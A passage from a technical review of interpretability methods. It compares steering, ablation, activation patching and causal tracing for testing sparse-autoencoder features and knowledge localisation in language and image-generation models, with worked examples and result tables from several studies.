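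All eight corrected both errors by steering, even when they had not worked out what was wrong or which feature was responsible. That is good news for debugging, but it is also a reason to be careful about trust based on successful edits, because a correct prediction after an edit does not mean that the person making the edit understood the feature.

### Writing the description from the edit

If activity and effect each give only partial information about a feature, a description can draw on both. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used both to describe features in the part of a vision-language model that processes images. They gave the model a blank white image, added one SAE feature's decoder direction at every position, and asked what the image showed. In one example, the language model described branches with small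 dark berries.

They compared this with the usual method, in which the model describes what the five most activating images have in common, and with a hybrid that shows the model those five images while also steering with the feature. The images had a heatmap over the active regions. To score a description, they had Stable Diffusion draw pictures from it and checked whether the feature was more active on these than on random photographs. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a drawn picture activates the feature more than a photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

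| Description based on | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

The hybrid did best in all three cases, and steering alone did worst. Ferrando and colleagues also had a segmentation model outline whatever the description named and measured how well the outline overlapped with the feature's active region. In Gemma's later layer, descriptions from steering alone had the best overlap, so their claim that the hybrid is best on every measure is slightly too strong.

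Steering helped most where the top images were misleading. If a feature for branches is most active on photographs of birds in trees, a model given only the photographs may describe a bird. Ferrando and colleagues looked at 300 Gemma features for which the two methods differed most in overlap. The method based on top images, used with heatmaps, described an animal in 125 cases where steering had correctly described the background. The hybrid made the same mistake in 116 cases. Hiding the inactive parts of the images, without any steering, reduced the number of such mistakes to 23.

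The study has good random controls. For 1,000 features, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the blank-image test with random directions and with other SAE features at the same strength. The descriptions scored 0.44 with random directions and 0.45 with other features, compared with 0.69 with the right feature. These controls matter because the largest Gemma model described a bird in flight when given the blank image without steering. A single description of a bird is therefore weak evidence, but invented descriptions like this can't explain the difference in average scores.

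They did not run this control for the hybrid. Showing the top images while steering with an unrelated feature would have tested whether the improvement comes from the right direction or from some general effect of steering.

All the scores in this study test detection, although the descriptions come partly from edits. The blank-image method writes a feature's label from the effect of steering and tests it against the feature's activity, which is the reverse of the usual order. Its score of 0.69 is modest, but it is evidence that for many of these features the steering effect and the activity concern the same thing. The hybrid scores higher but can't provide this evidence, because its descriptions draw on both steering and activity, and no independent edit is left to test them.

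The same approach could work in an image generator. Surkov and colleagues wrote captions based on a feature's activity and compared them with pictures made by switching on that feature alone. One could also caption those pictures without looking at the feature's activity, and check whether the captions predict which ordinary pictures activate it. A feature like the one for "coff", whose activity and effect match, would pass both tests, so the test pictures would still have to include cases that distinguish its label from the most similar alternatives.

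## Ablation and patching compared with editing

Steering tests whether adding a feature is enough to produce the labelled concept (sufficiency), while ablation tests whether the model needs the feature to produce it (necessity). Ablation gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses the feature, because it starts from something the model does on its own.

A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an image generator has two features, *a* and *b*, that both equal 1 in red pictures and 0 in all others. The table gives four invented rules that later layers could use to compute redness from them.

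| Redness | Adding only *a* to another picture | Removing *a* from a red picture | Role of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Red | Not red | The only route to red |
| The larger of *a* and *b* | Red | Still red | One of two routes |
| The smaller of *a* and *b* | Not red | Not red | Works only together with *b* |
| *b* | Not red | Still red | Irrelevant to red |

A backup route can keep ablation from revealing a feature that the model uses. Suppose the model makes every red picture using *a*, while *b* is normally 0 and rises to 1 only when *a* is missing. Removing *a* alone leaves the picture red, and only removing both would reveal the dependence. Real image models can also have parallel routes. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, the prompt enters both as a sequence of words and as a single summary that adjusts layers throughout the network. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*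 (2026) reports that suppressing a concept effectively required intervening on the summary as well. A backup might also explain why Bau and colleagues could not fully remove chairs from conference rooms generated by a GAN.

The opposite mistake comes from damage. A printer needs its power cable to print red, but the cable has nothing to do with red. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this problem in five language models. For each of six tasks, such as addition, they found the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed most responsible, and set their outputs to zero. They compared the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and composition:

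necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) ÷ normal accuracy

The chosen sets passed this test for five of the six tasks, but removing the set for a different task did almost as much harm. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. It was 29.4 and 26.8 points with individual neurons, and SAE features in one of the models were about as specific as neurons. A random control therefore isn't enough, as with steering. A researcher who ablates "red" should also check that ablating features for other concepts doesn't remove red equally well.

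### What to put in place of the removed value

Ablation always replaces a value with another one, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose redness is *r* × *u*, where *r* is 2 in red pictures and 0 in others, and *u* is 5 in every picture. Half the pictures are red. (This example is also invented.)

| Replacement value | Redness after replacing *r* | Redness after replacing *u* |
|---|---|---|
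| None | 10 | 10 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all pictures | 5 | 10 |
| Value from a picture without red | 0 | 10 |

Setting *u* or *r* to zero makes them look equally important to red, although *u* is the same whether or not a picture is red. Replacing *u* with its average correctly shows no effect on red, but replacing *r* with its average removes only half the red. Using a value from another picture gives a sensible answer for both, as long as the two pictures differ only in redness, which is hard to arrange. *ActErase* (2026), which erases concepts from images by copying in activations from another run, notes that copying whole activation maps often damages unrelated content, so it copies only the positions related to the concept.

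Zeroing a component is harsh in transformers because all components read from and write to the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones outside their normal range. Replacing an activation with an average can leave information about the prompt in place, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out. Researchers often compute a separate average for each position in the prompt, and if one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is its own activation.

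Zero is a more natural replacement value for most SAE features, because they are already zero on most inputs. An exception would be a feature that is almost always active, like the supposed climate feature in Llama.

The kind of ablation also matters for whole blocks. *TexTailor* (2026) tested the blocks of three image transformers one at a time, either removing the block or disabling only its text input. Disabling the text input did more harm, possibly because the block then adds something wrong to the image, while a removed block adds nothing.

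### Where a language model stores a fact and where an edit works

Activation patching can test for sufficiency, by copying activations from a run with the concept into a run without it, or for necessity, by copying in the other direction. Researchers developed *causal tracing*, a form of the sufficiency test, to find where language models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the places causal tracing finds are also the best places to edit.

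In one of their examples, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers:

tracing effect = (*P* restored − *P* noised) ÷ (*P* normal − *P* noised)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

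Earlier researchers had used average tracing results to choose the layer for ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, trying nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

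rewrite score = (*P* after − *P* before) ÷ (1 − *P* before)

If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, layers with a larger tracing effect should have higher rewrite scores. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

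Those figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles tracing. Their main conclusion also held when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

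They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so editing one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't test this explanation.

The result weakens the common inference that a concept must be stored where an edit succeeded, since nearly every layer of GPT-J would meet that criterion. A claim about a feature's location therefore needs edits of the same kind in other places, including places where they should fail. The result doesn't show that features found by other means are unfaithful. Hase and colleagues edited weights in whole layers, whereas steering changes activations along one direction, and researchers usually find SAE features by their activity. The result also doesn't discredit tracing, which may correctly show where a fact's information is in an ordinary run.

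Later results are mixed. With *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing linked a language model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with editing success across the layers of two models that write text by filling in blanks. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Both correlations are across layers, so even the higher one doesn't show that tracing can find the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

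### Where tracing did guide editing in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to words such as "Van Gogh", restored one layer at a time, and used CLIP to score how well the picture matched the original prompt.

Many layers of the U-net could restore a concept, but which layers did so depended on the type of concept. The U-net's first self-attention layer, for example, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, which turns the prompt into activations for the U-net, only the first self-attention layer restored all of these types of concept, and it did so at the last word of the subject.

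They then edited that layer's output matrix *W*. To remove a style, they paired prompts that named it with neutral ones. For each pair, *k* is the input to the matrix for the original prompt and *v* is the output they wanted instead. The new matrix minimises

Σ‖*Wk* − *v*‖² + λ‖*W* − *W*₀‖²

where *W*₀ is the original matrix and λ limits how far the new one can move from it. Editing this layer removed styles and objects and updated facts. For example, CLIP similarity to an outdated US president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit in any of the other 11 layers did not produce the intended change.

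A claim about location needs this kind of comparison between locations, and here tracing identified the right one. This result doesn't contradict the GPT-J result. Tracing found the same layer for every type of concept, so the study didn't test whether tracing can identify different layers for different concepts. A different editing method might also have worked in the later layers.

The finding didn't hold for newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single such layer in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. In the U-net of Stable Diffusion 2.1, several layers could each restore an object on its own, so an edit would have to change all of them.

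LocoGen therefore withholds information instead of restoring it. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a neutral prompt, such as one for a painting, while the other layers still receive "in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, the other layers can't produce it on their own. Two layers were enough to remove a style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, removing a style took three layers and removing an object took five. Five people compared pictures made with and without the change, and their judgments confirmed the expected difference 92.6% of the time.

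In the 2023 study, restoring a single cross-attention layer usually did not bring a concept back. The two results are compatible if these layers are needed for style but can't produce it alone, like *a* in the third row of the first table.

Withholding the prompt had worked in all three models, but editing the weights of the selected layers worked only in Stable Diffusion and SDXL, not in DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure in DeepFloyd to the edit, which changed only the subject's last word. DeepFloyd's text encoder also puts relevant information in later words. An edit can therefore fail because of the editing method even when it targets the right layers.

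### Diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They ranked blocks by how strongly attention carried the concept's words into the image, then gave the top blocks a neutral prompt without those words. The ranking doesn't use the effect of withholding the words, so that effect is a fair test of the ranking.

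In PixArt-α, withholding the words from four of the 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, though Van Gogh's style took about 12 blocks. To check their ranking of the blocks, Zarei and colleagues also tried every run of six adjacent blocks. The best run lowered a style score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six blocks from the ranking lowered it to 0.778, which is 86% of that reduction. The ranking therefore found influential blocks, much as patching found influential layers in music generators.

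They then fine-tuned only five blocks to remove the styles of 30 artists. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and preserved other content better. But it doesn't show that these were the right five, because changing any five blocks might do less damage than changing all 28. *FreeCus* (2025) presents a method for placing a given subject in new scenes and includes a more relevant control, comparing its ten selected layers with ten random ones. Using the random layers changed a subject's hairstyle and lost other details, although the evidence is a few example pictures.

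The size of an activation is a poor guide to how much the model's output depends on it. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś et al., 2026) examined what one block of FLUX.1 adds at each of 4,096 image positions. The largest addition was 120 to 160 times the size of the median one. Zeroing the largest 1% made no visible difference, whereas zeroing all of them removed the requested hair curliness, facial expression or season. Butt and colleagues conclude that this is the block to steer, but they add their steering vector at this block and every later one, so their successful edits don't test whether the block is the right place.

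Patching can also show that part of a model carries enough information to produce a scene. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studies FLUX.2 Klein, which can edit a supplied picture. In one example, the instruction was to add a traffic cone to a parking garage. The researchers copied the activations at the prompt's words into a separate text-to-image run. Activations from the eighth block were enough for that run to generate both the cone and the garage, so by that block these activations carried information from the picture.

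### SAeUron: ablation as an edit

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used SAE features to stop a diffusion model from drawing chosen concepts. Their model was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. They first bypassed each cross-attention block in turn, passing its input on unchanged. Bypassing one block almost eliminated the style, and bypassing another degraded objects most, though they remained visible. They then trained an SAE on each of these two blocks.

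To choose features, they used the same kind of score as RIEBench, comparing pictures with and without the concept separately at each denoising step. This selected one feature per step for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. During generation, wherever a selected feature's value *s* is above its average, SAeUron changes it to

*s′* = γ*μs*

Here *μ* is the feature's average value in pictures with the concept, and γ is negative. If the feature's current value *s* is 3, *μ* is 2 and γ is −5, the new value is −30. Cywiński and Deja call this ablation, but setting the feature to zero would lower it by only 3, while their edit lowers it by 33. They used a γ of −1 for every style and between −1 and −30 for objects. An edit this strong can remove a concept from the picture even if the feature normally contributes only part of it, so its success is weak evidence that the feature is necessary.

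Classifiers then judged which styles and objects were still recognisable:

| Removed | Removed concept not recognised | Others of the same kind recognised | Concepts of the other kind recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| One object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

The results for styles are very good, but removing an object was less precise. The classifier then recognised the picture's style only 76.8% of the time. SalUn, which fine-tunes the model, removed objects slightly more often (86.9%) and kept the style recognisable in 99.6% of pictures, so removing an object doesn't have to damage the style. The large multipliers may be partly responsible for the damage.

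Cywiński and Deja also steered with the style features in the positive direction, using an empty prompt, and the resulting pictures showed the expected styles. The evidence now comes from both directions, and the researchers had selected the features by activity alone, which together give good support for the control claim. To support necessity as well, one would set the features to zero and compare the result with zeroing other features that are equally active in the same pictures.

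The method depends on what the SAE has learned. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half the styles, it removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51% of the others. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that training without labels can spread a concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to remove. A model may still store a concept that no longer appears in its outputs.
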